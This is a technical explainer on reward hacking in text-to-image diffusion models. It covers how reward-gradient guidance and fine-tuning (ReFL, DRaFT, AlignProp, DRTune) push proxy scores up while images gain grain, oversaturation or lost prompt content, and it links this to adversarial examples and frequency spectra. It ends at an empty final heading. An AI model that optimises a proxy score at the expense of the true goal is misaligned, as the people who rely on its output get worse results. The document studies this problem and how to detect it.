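# Reward hacking in text-to-image models: how reward gradients produce high-frequency artifacts

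## How a learned score steers an image generator

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Many of the best-known ones, including Stable Diffusion and FLUX, are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in small steps until an image remains. They learn from captioned images gathered from the web, so they learn to imitate that collection, including its mediocre photographs and sloppy captions. To get pictures that people like, developers add a second network, a reward model, which gives an image (usually together with its prompt) one score meant to predict human preference. They then steer the generator towards images that score higher.

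Pushing an image generator toward a higher learned score works up to a point. Beyond that, the score can keep rising while the pictures turn garish or omit much of what the prompt describes, which researchers call reward hacking. When the push follows the gradient of the score, the direction in which a small change raises the score fastest, the images often fill with unnatural fine texture. A common explanation is that the optimizer raises the score by changing detail people barely see.

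### From noise to image

During training, a developer takes a clean image $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The coefficient $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows, so $x_t$ goes from a clean image to pure noise. A network $\epsilon_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, learns to predict the noise from $x_t$, $t$ and the prompt $c$. Generation reverses this process, starting from pure noise $x_T$ and repeatedly predicting the noise and removing a little of it, typically for a few dozen steps. Flow-matching models such as FLUX predict which direction to move $x_t$ instead of predicting the noise, but they also turn noise into an image step by step, and the same steering methods work on them with small changes to the formulas.

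Rearranging the mixing formula gives an estimate of the finished image at any step along the way:

$$\hat x_0(x_t)=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Early in denoising, this estimate is blurry, roughly an average of all the images that could still emerge. Layout settles first and fine texture last. This matters for steering because reward models learn from finished images. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) scored the estimate at each of 40 denoising steps. Every image scored low up to about step 15. The better ones began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, but the scores reliably separated good generations from bad ones only after step 30.

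Most current models denoise in a latent space rather than on pixels. They use an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder trained to compress images and a decoder trained to restore them. In the early Stable Diffusion models, the encoder turns a 512-by-512 color image into a 64-by-64 grid with four numbers per cell, which is 48 times fewer numbers. After denoising, the decoder turns the grid back into pixels. A reward gradient computed on the pixels therefore has to pass back through the decoder before it reaches the generator.

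### The scores

CLIP, the network behind most of these scores, has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which outputs a vector. It was trained on 400 million captioned web images to produce similar vectors for matching images and captions and dissimilar vectors for mismatched ones. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman et al., 2021) uses the similarity of the two vectors directly to measure how well a caption fits an image, without any data on human preferences. Its version of CLIP takes an input of 224 by 224 pixels, so larger images must be shrunk before scoring.

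LAION, the group behind a large open collection of web images, fitted a linear model on top of CLIP's image encoder to predict people's ratings. The resulting model, usually called Aesthetic Score, does not use the prompt.

The other three common scores come from people choosing between images made for the same prompt. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, logged the choices of volunteers who were generating pictures for themselves in a web app. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, paid annotators to rank images instead, as did Xu and colleagues. All three groups then trained a network so that the chosen image $x_w$ would score above the rejected one $x_l$:

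$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x_w,c)-r(x_l,c)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. (Kirstain and Wu write their losses differently, but for a clear choice between two images they reduce to this one.)

| Score | Developed by | Built on | Training data | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | Hessel and colleagues | CLIP, unchanged | 400 million image-caption pairs | Cosine similarity times 2.5, with negatives set to zero; many papers omit the factor |
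| Aesthetic Score | LAION | CLIP, image half only | Ratings of photographs, generated images and logos | A rating on a scale of roughly 1 to 10 |
| PickScore | Kirstain and colleagues | CLIP | 583,747 choices by app users | Scaled similarity of prompt and image, often around 20 to 22 |
| HPSv2 | Wu and colleagues | CLIP | 645,090 choices by paid annotators | Similarity times 100; some papers omit the factor |
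| ImageReward | Xu and colleagues | BLIP, another image-text network | 136,892 comparisons | A single number, which can be negative |

The preference models do well on the kind of images they were built for. On held-out prompts, PickScore agreed with the users' own choices 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for human experts trying to predict those choices. But the loss above only constrains the score for images like those in the comparisons, which are ordinary outputs of generators from 2022 and 2023, plus some photographs. An optimizer can produce images unlike any of these.

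### Where the gradient enters

Because a reward model is a neural network, the backpropagation used to train it can also compute $\nabla_x r$, which lists how much the score would change for a small change in each pixel. Developers can use this gradient in three places.

Gradient guidance adds it to the sampling step and leaves the model's weights alone:

$$x_{t-1}=\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c)+s\,\nabla_{x_t}\,r\big(\hat x_0(x_t),c\big)+\sigma_t z$$

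The first term is the step the model would take without the reward, $s$ sets how strongly the reward changes that step, and $\sigma_t z$ is the fresh noise that many samplers add. The finished image does not exist yet, so the reward model scores the estimate $\hat x_0$, which is blurry in the early steps.

Reward fine-tuning changes the weights instead. Writing $g_\theta(x_T,c)$ for the whole chain from starting noise to finished image, and $\eta$ for the step size, the update is

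$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,r\big(g_\theta(x_T,c),c\big)$$

Once training ends, the change applies to every prompt without extra computation. Backpropagating through the full denoising chain takes a lot of memory, so Xu and colleagues stopped at a random step between 30 and 40, estimated the final image from there, and backpropagated through only that step. They also kept the original training loss to slow overfitting to the reward.

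Noise optimization holds the weights fixed and adjusts the random starting point, usually for one image at a time:

$$x_T\leftarrow x_T+\eta\,\nabla_{x_T}\,r\big(g_\theta(x_T,c),c\big)$$

By the chain rule, each of these updates contains the pixel gradient $\nabla_x r$, multiplied by the derivative of the image with respect to the latent, the weights or the noise. If the reward model is oversensitive to some fine texture, that sensitivity affects all three updates. How much of the texture appears in the image depends on how readily the generator can produce it.

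### What reward hacking looks like

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true objective $r^*$, which nobody can observe directly, from the proxy $\tilde r$ that the optimizer uses. It defines reward hacking as optimization that shifts probability towards outputs with high $\tilde r$ while $r^*$ gets worse. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) gives a practical definition for images, in which scores rise while people judge the pictures to be worse. It is reasonable to include a weaker case too, where the score rises but quality stays the same.

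Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, for which the score is no longer a reliable measure of quality. Following the reward's gradient is an efficient way to find such outputs. Image classifiers are known to have the same weakness to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly in a direction chosen to change the network's output greatly.

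Describing the damage requires the notion of spatial frequency, which is how fast brightness or color changes across an image. A sky that fades from blue to white is low frequency; so is the general layout of a scene. Fur, gravel and film grain are high frequency. The symptoms that researchers report under reward hacking are:

- grain, a speckle over surfaces that ought to be smooth
- grid patterns, a regular weave or checkerboard
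- oversaturation, with colors too vivid for the scene
- lost prompt content, such as a missing object or a wrong count
- sameness, where different prompts or starting noises give nearly the same picture

Only the first two are high-frequency artifacts. Oversaturation can cover half the image in one flat color, which is very low in frequency, and sameness shows up only across multiple images. Some of the problems on the list also occur without a reward gradient. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained a generator by trial and error, using only the values of HPS, and still got oversaturated pictures with duplicated limbs and bent tennis rackets. Fine detail can therefore explain at most part of reward hacking.

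### Telling hacking from improvement

The reward rises both when images improve and when the generator hacks the reward, so researchers need another measurement. The one that requires the least effort is a cross-reward check, in which researchers optimize the generator against one reward model and see whether the scores from other reward models rise or fall.

Tuning an image generator on one reward can also raise its other scores, even when the images get worse. In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on several rewards. Tuning on PickScore raised PickScore from 22.03 to 22.72, as expected, but it also raised ImageReward from 0.955 to 1.106 and Aesthetic Score from 6.56 to 6.92. HPSv2 did not change, and CLIP score fell from 0.340 to 0.332. Someone checking only the preference and aesthetic scores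 would have concluded that the model had clearly improved. But Ba and colleagues describe the images as distorted in style and color, and the color score on GenEval, a benchmark that checks objects, counts and colors against the prompt, fell from 0.80 to 0.74.

One likely reason is that CLIP score, Aesthetic Score, PickScore and HPSv2 are all built on CLIP, so all four may miss whatever CLIP's image encoder fails to capture. ImageReward is somewhat more independent because it is built on BLIP, though BLIP was also trained to match images with text. Hong and colleagues tested for common blind spots with 202 pairs of images, each containing one image with visible artifacts and one without. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, which is close to chance, compared with 42% for Aesthetic Score and 68% for ImageReward. The artifacts were mostly structural faults, such as fused or duplicated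 objects, so the test does not settle whether the scorers are equally insensitive to grain. It is still a good reason not to treat agreement among the four CLIP-based scores as independent confirmation.

Researchers can avoid the problem by asking people which of two images they prefer and reporting the win rate. But human annotators are expensive, and they disagree. Xu and colleagues found that two annotators agreed on only about 65% of pairs, so a small study can easily miss a small loss of quality. Many papers instead use a large vision-language model as the judge, which is cheap but reintroduces a learned score with unknown blind spots.

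Another approach measures how far the images have moved from what the base model, the generator before any reward was applied to it, would have made. The standard quantity is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It also serves as a brake during optimization, in an objective that Wang and colleagues give for language models and that carries over to images:

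$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,c)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}\big)$$

A larger $\beta$ keeps the generator closer to the base model. The ideal solution is the reward-tilted distribution, which is the base distribution reweighted by the exponential of the scaled reward. A latent diffusion model does not readily give the probability of a finished image, so researchers either add up the divergence over the denoising steps or use a substitute, usually FID (Fréchet Inception Distance). FID passes two sets of images through a recognition network and compares the mean and covariance of the resulting features.

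Any successful steering moves the distribution, so a large distance does not by itself show that the images got worse. When Kirstain and colleagues ranked nine models by FID against real photographs, the ranking correlated at −0.90 with that of human judges, meaning that people tended to prefer the models with worse FID. A large distance is only a sign that the reward model may be scoring images it cannot judge reliably.

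The most direct tool for measuring fine texture is the frequency spectrum. A Fourier transform splits an image into waves of different spatial frequencies, and averaging their power over all directions gives a curve of power against frequency. In natural photographs, power falls off at roughly the inverse square of the frequency. Grain raises the high-frequency end of the curve, and a grid pattern adds a spike. The spectrum needs to be compared with the base model's on the same prompts, since a sharp photograph of gravel also has a lot of high-frequency power. An image with a normal spectrum is free of grain but may still be missing an object named in the prompt.

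### A score can fail before anyone optimizes it

All of this assumes that the scores are reliable on ordinary images and fail only when a generator is optimized against them. Ba and colleagues give some reason to doubt that. They took 800 short prompts, had a language model write richer versions with more detail and atmosphere, and generated images from both with six different models. On all six, images from the richer prompts averaged lower on CLIP score, HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward. They averaged higher on Aesthetic Score, which is computed without the prompt.

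Their explanation is that CLIP rewards a match in content between image and text. If $I(v;t)$ is the information that image $v$ shares with text $t$, and $I(v|t)$ the information only the image has, they approximate the score as

$$\text{CLIP}(v,t)\approx\frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\big(I(v;t)+I(v|t)\big)}}$$

Extra scenery increases $I(v|t)$, which is in the denominator, so the score drops. This explanation fits the pattern, but it is more an analogy than a derivation, because a similarity between learned vectors is not literally a ratio of information.

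The size of the effect varies a lot. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, ImageReward fell substantially, from 0.188 to −0.078. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, PickScore barely changed, from 22.034 to 22.012, and HPSv2 changed by only about a thousandth on most models. The claim that the richer images were better is mostly an assumption based on how they were made. Experts checked a sample of 1,000 from the study's related training set, but for compliance with the requirements, not for preference. In a separate test, PickScore ranked a detailed image above the one users had originally preferred in 75% of cases, though the detailed images came from a newer generator, which probably helped them. These results suggest that the scorers undervalue detail the prompt does not mention, CLIP and ImageReward more than PickScore and HPSv2.

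Optimizers can raise scores by adding fine detail even though the scorers mark detail down on average. Ba and colleagues warn that optimizing these scorers would give sparse, plain images, but when they tuned on PickScore, the images became more detailed, with the distorted style and color described above. The penalty is an average over natural detail such as backgrounds and lighting, whereas a gradient adds whatever specific pattern raises the score, and that pattern need not resemble anything in the comparison data.

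## Classifier guidance and the effect of adversarial training

Before any of the preference models described above existed, researchers steered diffusion models with the gradient of a separate image classifier to produce a picture of a chosen class, such as a corgi. After early trials on very small images, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) scaled the method up to ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*. They called it classifier guidance. The method soon raised the suspicion that following a classifier's gradient might fool the classifier without improving the picture.

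### From Bayes' rule to the sampling step

Classifier guidance needs a classifier $p_\phi(y|x_t)$ that estimates the probability of class $y$ from a noisy image. Dhariwal and Nichol trained theirs on images with the same noise that the diffusion model removes, so it works directly on $x_t$ without the estimate $\hat x_0$.

In one denoising step, the base model draws $x_{t-1}$ from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. To take the class into account as well, Bayes' rule gives

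$$p(x_{t-1}|x_t,y)\;\propto\;p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t)\;p_\phi(y|x_{t-1})$$

Sampling from this product exactly is intractable. But a single step changes the image only slightly, so the log-probability of the class is close to linear over the range where $x_{t-1}$ is likely to fall:

$$\log p_\phi(y|x_{t-1})\approx\text{const}+(x_{t-1}-\mu)^\top g,\qquad g=\nabla_x\log p_\phi(y|x)\big|_{x=\mu}$$

Adding this to the logarithm of the normal density and completing the square gives

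$$-\tfrac12(x_{t-1}-\mu-\Sigma g)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x_{t-1}-\mu-\Sigma g)+\text{const}$$

This is again a normal distribution, with the same covariance and a mean shifted by $\Sigma g$. With a scale $s$ to adjust the strength, the guided step is

$$x_{t-1}=\mu+s\,\Sigma\,g+\Sigma^{1/2}z$$

where $z$ is random noise. It is the gradient guidance formula from the previous section, with the log-probability of the class as the reward. The extra factor $\Sigma$ ties the push to the amount of fresh noise in the step, so a gradient of a given size moves the image less in the late steps, when fine texture settles.

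Bayes' rule gives $s=1$. Because $s\nabla\log p=\nabla\log p^s$, a larger scale roughly targets $p(x)\,p(y|x)^s$, the reward-tilted distribution for this reward. The match is inexact because sharpening the classifier at every noise level is not the same as adding noise to images from that distribution.

Dhariwal and Nichol tried the method on two base models, one that takes a class label as input and one that doesn't. Precision here is the share of generated images that fall within the region of real images. Recall is the share of real images that fall within the region of generated images, so low recall means the generated images lack variety.

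| Base model | Guidance scale | FID (lower is better) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores labels | none | 26.21 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Ignores labels | 1 | 33.03 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Ignores labels | 10 | 12.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Takes the label | none | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Takes the label | 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Takes the label | 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

At a guidance scale of 1, the classifier gave the first base model's finished images about a 50% probability of belonging to the intended class, but they did not look like that class. At a scale of 10, the probability rose to nearly 100% and the images did look like the class. The classifier's score was therefore too high at first, but increasing the scale still helped, which is the opposite of what reward hacking would predict. With the second base model, a scale of 10 was too high. FID was double its value at a scale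 of 1, and recall fell to about half its unguided value.

Dhariwal and Nichol concluded that they could raise the guidance scale tenfold without producing adversarial examples. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, were less sure. They pointed out that guided sampling can be seen as a gradient-based attack on an image classifier, and that FID and similar metrics also rely on a classifier's features. Using a different classifier for the metric than for guidance is weak protection, because one adversarial example often fools several classifiers with different architectures or training data, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) note in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

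Ho and Salimans proposed a way to guide diffusion models without a classifier. Their method runs the diffusion model with and without the label and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. Stable Diffusion and many other text-to-image models use this method to follow prompts. Steering with a reward model again uses the gradient of a separate network, as classifier guidance does.

### Why the gradient need not point to a better picture

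If the classifier gave the true probabilities everywhere, its gradient would point toward images more typical of the class. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, because guidance uses the classifier's gradient, but the training loss, $-\log p_\phi(y|x)$ for the correct label, depends only on the classifier's outputs at the training images. Two functions can agree at any finite set of points and have completely different gradients there.

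Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, support this point with a proof adapted from earlier work. A classifier computes a raw score $h_j(x)$ for each class $j$ and turns these scores into probabilities. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every raw score leaves the loss and the accuracy unchanged on every input, but it changes the gradient of each raw score by $\nabla g$, which can be anything. The proof does not actually cover guidance, though. Guidance differentiates the log-probability

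$$\log p_\phi(y|x)=h_y(x)-\log\sum_j\exp h_j(x)$$

and $g$ cancels out of this expression just as it cancels out of the loss. The argument from finite data still holds, but it only shows that the gradient could be unreliable, not that it is.

A linear score shows how much a bad slope could matter. A 512-by-512 color image $x$ has $n=512\times512\times3=786{,}432$ values. Suppose the score is $w^\top x$, where the $n$ weights all have the same size $m$ but differ in sign, and every image value changes by $\epsilon=1/255$, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

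- If each value moves in the direction of its weight, every change adds to the score, which rises by $\epsilon mn$.
- If each value moves up or down at random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically shifts by about $\epsilon m\sqrt n$ (the standard deviation).

The ratio is $\sqrt n\approx887$. It is smaller when the weights are unequal, about 708 if they are normally distributed. Either way, a change too faint to see can move the score hundreds of times as much as random noise of the same strength.

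For the same reason, training on randomly perturbed images gives little protection. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked networks that recognize handwritten digits, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images. The error rate was still 86.2% for a network trained with random noise of the same size, but only 17.9% for one trained on attacked images. The guidance classifier also learns from noisy images, but its noise is often far stronger. Kawar and colleagues cite evidence that such training makes gradients somewhat easier to interpret, though less so than training on attacked images.

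Real networks are not linear, so the factor of 887 is best taken as an illustration of how small aligned changes add up, not as an estimate for any actual reward model. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, a 2019 paper, found more non-linearity along the adversarial direction than along random ones, which contradicts the idea that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear.

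The example also doesn't determine what the change looks like, because the aligned shift follows the signs of the weights. If the weights are positive in the top half of the image and negative in the bottom half, the top gets slightly brighter and the bottom slightly darker, which is a low-frequency change. If the signs alternate from pixel to pixel, the shift is a high-frequency checkerboard.

### Guiding with an adversarially trained classifier

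Adversarial training attacks the classifier while it learns. For noisy images, the objective is

$$\min_\phi\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho}-\log p_\phi(y|x_t+\delta)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the worst small change $\delta$ an attacker could make, and the outer minimum trains the classifier to give the right label despite it. In a linear classifier, this works much like a penalty on the total size of the weights, so training keeps a weight only if it helps classification more than it helps an attacker.

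Kawar and colleagues trained a classifier this way on 128-by-128 ImageNet images, with the same architecture that Dhariwal and Nichol had used. For each training image, they:

1. added the noise of a randomly chosen denoising step
2. changed the result in up to seven small steps along the gradient of the loss, keeping the total change within $\rho=0.5$
3. stopped as soon as the classifier got the label wrong
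4. trained the classifier on the changed image with its correct label

A change of that size averages less than one 8-bit brightness level across the 49,152 values in an image. Stopping the attack early matters because a full one on an already noisy image would overwhelm a classifier that has only begun training.

They then guided Dhariwal and Nichol's diffusion model with this classifier and compared the results with those from Dhariwal and Nichol's own classifier. They used the best guidance scale for each, which was 1 for the robust classifier and 0.5 for the ordinary one. They computed the scores from 50,000 images per method.

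| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

People compared 200 pairs of images, each pair generated with the same class and random seed, and judged which image was more realistic and closer to the description. The robust classifier's image won in 61.5% of pairs and the ordinary classifier's in 31.5%. The margin was smaller across the 5,018 individual answers, of which 40.4% favored the robust classifier, 32.4% favored the ordinary one, and the rest called the images equal.

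The improvement from adversarial training appears real but modest. The non-robust gradient accounted for most of the gain over no guidance, cutting FID from 5.91 to 2.97, and adversarial training cut it by only another 0.12. The choice of scale does not explain the difference, because with both classifiers at a scale of 1, the robust one still had higher precision (0.82 against 0.80) and recall (0.56 against 0.53). But Kawar and colleagues took the ordinary classifier from the earlier work, so other differences in training could have contributed. In a smaller test on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 images, they trained both classifiers themselves. The best FID was 7.58 with the robust classifier, 7.62 with the ordinary one, and 7.67 without guidance.

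The experiment also gives only indirect evidence about high-frequency artifacts. Kawar and colleagues show gradients from both classifiers, and those from the robust classifier highlight the object with visibly less noise. They judged this by eye and did not measure the frequency spectrum of the gradients or the finished images. In the few cases where the ordinary classifier produced the better image, the difference was mostly in lighting, saturation and focus.

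Kawar and colleagues suggested extending the method to CLIP, which would have brought it close to today's reward models. In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim (2026) consider an equally robust reward model impractical because it would need a more expressive network and more labeled data. They instead flatten the reward during fine-tuning.

### High-frequency patterns in feature visualization

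The same problem had already appeared in feature visualization, a method for studying what networks have learned. The method starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the image along the gradient that makes a chosen neuron respond more strongly. It uses no generator, so nothing keeps the image natural. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) reports that this produces noise and meaningless high-frequency patterns to which the network responds strongly. If the optimization runs long enough, some of what the neuron really detects tends to appear, but the patterns dominate.

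They link the patterns to adversarial examples and suggest a more specific cause, though they say they do not fully understand it. Many image networks shrink the image by sliding a small window across it and skipping positions. If the window is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, every other pixel falls into two windows and the pixels between fall into one. In two dimensions, a pixel falls into one, two or four windows. Each pixel's gradient is the sum of the contributions from its windows, so the gradient's strength varies in a checkerboard pattern even where the image is smooth. Many versions of CLIP instead cut the image into patches that do not overlap, so this explanation does not directly apply to them.

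Olah and colleagues describe several ways to suppress the patterns:

- **Penalizing high frequencies.** Researchers blur the image between steps or penalize differences between neighboring pixels, which also weakens real edges.
- **Moving the image.** A small random shift, rotation or rescaling before each step means that only patterns that survive the movement build up.
- **Using a learned model of images.** This gives the most photorealistic results, but it becomes hard to tell what came from the network under study and what came from the image model.
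- **Changing the coordinates.** Researchers optimize the strength of each spatial frequency instead of each pixel, scaled so that all frequencies start with equal energy.

Classifier guidance is an example of the learned-model approach. The diffusion model pulls each step back toward natural images, which is probably why Dhariwal and Nichol could use a large guidance scale without the noise that appears when nothing constrains the pixels.

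Changing the coordinates changes which direction is steepest but leaves the objective and its best solutions the same. Even with all other remedies switched off, this seemed to reduce the high-frequency patterns. The texture therefore depends partly on how the optimizer moves through the space of images and partly on what the network responds to, so the same reward model could produce different textures under guidance, fine-tuning and noise optimization.

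### Whether adversarial changes are high-frequency

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured the spectrum of adversarial changes. They attacked a classifier on every test image, subtracted the original from the attacked version, and averaged the spectra of the differences. The changes were spread evenly over all frequencies for an ordinary classifier, but were concentrated at low frequencies, much like natural images, for an adversarially trained one. Many researchers had assumed that adversarial changes consist of fine detail because they are hard to see, and some had tried to defend classifiers by compressing images to remove that detail.

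A change whose energy is spread evenly across frequencies still looks like fine grain. In a two-dimensional image, only a quarter of the frequency components lie in the lower half of the range both horizontally and vertically, so three quarters of the energy is in finer patterns. Natural images have very little power there, so the change stands out. The common view that these changes are high-frequency is partly right, because they are high-frequency compared with photographs, even though their energy is not concentrated at high frequencies.

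Yin and colleagues nonetheless warn against treating fine detail as the whole problem. When they added single waves of different frequencies to images, ordinary classifiers made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies, so an attacker who couldn't alter fine detail could use coarser patterns. Fine detail also helps classifiers identify images. A classifier trained and tested on ImageNet pictures that kept little but their high frequencies was still right more than half the time, although people could barely see anything in them. Some sensitivity to fine texture is therefore not simply a defect, since a classifier should learn it from its data.

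Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* that the frequency of adversarial changes depends on the dataset. They measured which frequencies in an adversarial change most affect a classifier's output. On CIFAR-10, these were high frequencies, and adversarial training shifted them lower. On ImageNet and its reduced version, TinyImageNet, the most influential frequencies were already low to middle before any adversarial training. The pattern held with a second architecture and with a different limit on the size of the attack. It also held when they shrank the larger images, so image size alone does not explain it.

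In a separate experiment that supports this, Maiya and colleagues trained classifiers with 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies removed. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Classifiers trained on the larger datasets evidently depend much more on coarse structure, which gives an attacker a reason to target it.

The two studies' findings conflict less than their framing suggests. Both find that adversarial changes are not purely high-frequency and that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shifts them to lower frequencies. Yin and colleagues used a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, so the shift they found from high to low frequencies may not hold for other datasets. The studies also differ in that one measured the finished changes and the other measured the classifier's sensitivity to them. Many attacks keep only the sign of the gradient at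 each pixel. Maiya and colleagues note that this turns some low-frequency content into high-frequency content, so a finished attack can be higher-frequency than the gradient that produced it. Guidance adds the gradient without taking its sign.

Later work has added causes beyond the dataset. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that the changes made by attacks were more concentrated at low frequencies when the classifier relied more on low frequencies than an ordinary one does. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, took the Fourier transform of the classifier's gradient and found that the frequencies that dominate it depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) still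 describes the findings on high- and low-frequency vulnerability as contradictory.

All of these measurements come from classifiers. The popular reward models learned from large, varied images, so ImageNet is a better guide to them than CIFAR-10, and the ImageNet results suggest their weak points could well lie at low or middle frequencies. Evidence from the reward models themselves is needed to show that they are oversensitive to high frequencies. Even if current ones are, this need not be permanent, since Krishnamachari and colleagues changed which frequencies a classifier was sensitive to by adding a penalty during training.

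## Fine-tuning on reward gradients

Unlike guidance, reward fine-tuning changes the generator's weights, so a flaw in the reward model can affect every later image. Four methods from 2023 and 2024 established this approach: DRaFT, AlignProp, DRTune and ReFL, the one-step method of Xu and colleagues. They differ mainly in which denoising steps receive the gradient. Late steps mostly settle fine detail, so a gradient confined to them might change texture but have little effect on layout.

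### The shared training loop

Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, introduced DRaFT. Their objective is the average reward over prompts $c$ and starting noises $x_T$:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{c,\,x_T}\big[r(g_\theta(x_T,c),c)\big]$$

All four methods raise it by repeating the same loop:

1. draw a prompt and some noise, and denoise it into an image
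2. score the image with the reward model
3. pass the gradient of the score back through the reward model, the decoder and some or all of the denoising steps
4. change the weights slightly in the direction that raises the score

The same network runs at every denoising step, so the full gradient is a sum with one term per step:

$$\nabla_\theta r=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\Big(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_{t-1}}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{x_0}r$$

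Read from the right, the term for step $t$ is the reward gradient with respect to the finished image, propagated back through the later steps and then multiplied by the direct effect of the weights at step $t$. Truncated backpropagation keeps only the terms for the last $K$ steps.

Memory was the first obstacle to fine-tuning on reward gradients. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, the AlignProp paper, that backpropagating through 50 steps of Stable Diffusion would need about a terabyte. They halved this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a small correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. Gradient checkpointing, which discards intermediate results and recomputes them when needed, reduced the total to 15 gigabytes. DRaFT also uses both techniques.

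| Method | Steps that receive the gradient | Image that the reward model scores |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | One, chosen at random near the end | Estimate $\hat x_0$ from that step |
| DRaFT | All | Finished image |
| DRaFT-K | The last $K$ | Finished image |
| DRaFT-LV | The last one, repeated with fresh noise | Finished image, plus versions noised slightly and denoised again |
| AlignProp | The last $K$, with $K$ drawn at random from 0 to 50 | Finished image |
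| DRTune | A few, evenly spaced over the chain | Estimate $\hat x_0$ from a random late step |

DRaFT-LV is designed to reduce the noise in gradients from a single last step. It repeatedly adds a little noise to the finished image, removes it with one denoising step and scores the result, then sums the gradients. With two repeats, Clark and colleagues needed about half as much training as with DRaFT-1, though each update took roughly 10% more computation.

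DRTune comes from Wu, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, by some of the researchers behind HPSv2. It reaches the early steps cheaply by treating the network's input as a constant during backpropagation, written $\mathrm{sg}$ for "stop gradient":

$$x_{t-1}=a_t\,x_t+b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(\mathrm{sg}(x_t),t,c)+\sigma_t z$$

The gradient then flows back only through the first term, so $\nabla_{x_t}r=(a_1a_2\cdots a_t)\,\nabla_{x_0}r$. Each step receives the same spatial pattern, rescaled by a number. This approximation ignores how a change at one step would affect the network's output at later steps, but it avoids the product of dozens of network derivatives that makes the exact gradient unstable.

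### How many steps to train

Clark et al. and Prabhudesai et al. both varied the number of steps while training on HPSv2 and got opposite results. The table shows their scores on a 0–100 scale, assuming the AlignProp figures are HPSv2 scores multiplied by ten.

| Steps that receive the gradient | Clark and colleagues | Prabhudesai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 27.0 | 27.4 |
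| Last 1 | 34.7 | 29.1 |
| Last 5 | 35.0 | – |
| Last 10 | 34.3 | 31.4 |
| Last 30 | 31.2 | – |
| All 50 | 30.3 | – |
| Random number from 0 to 50 | – | 33.0 |

Clark and colleagues attribute the poor results of backpropagating through many steps to exploding gradients. Tightly capping the size of the gradient helped the 50-step version a lot, but it still did worse than versions with fewer steps. When Prabhudesai and colleagues backpropagated through the whole chain, the model collapsed within two training epochs and produced the same image for every prompt. They therefore randomized the number of steps they backpropagated through.

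The two groups used different prompts, training lengths and settings, so the one-step version's low score in the AlignProp study may only mean that it learned more slowly. Wu and colleagues gave each method two hours on four A100 processors, and AlignProp came last on HPS v2.1. These scores don't settle which depth gives better images, because a higher score can also come from more hacking. Human judgments slightly favor greater depth. In 500 judgments per question, people preferred AlignProp's image quality to ReFL's 71.2% of the time and found its images more consistent with the prompt 65.0% of the time.

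### Whether truncation favors texture

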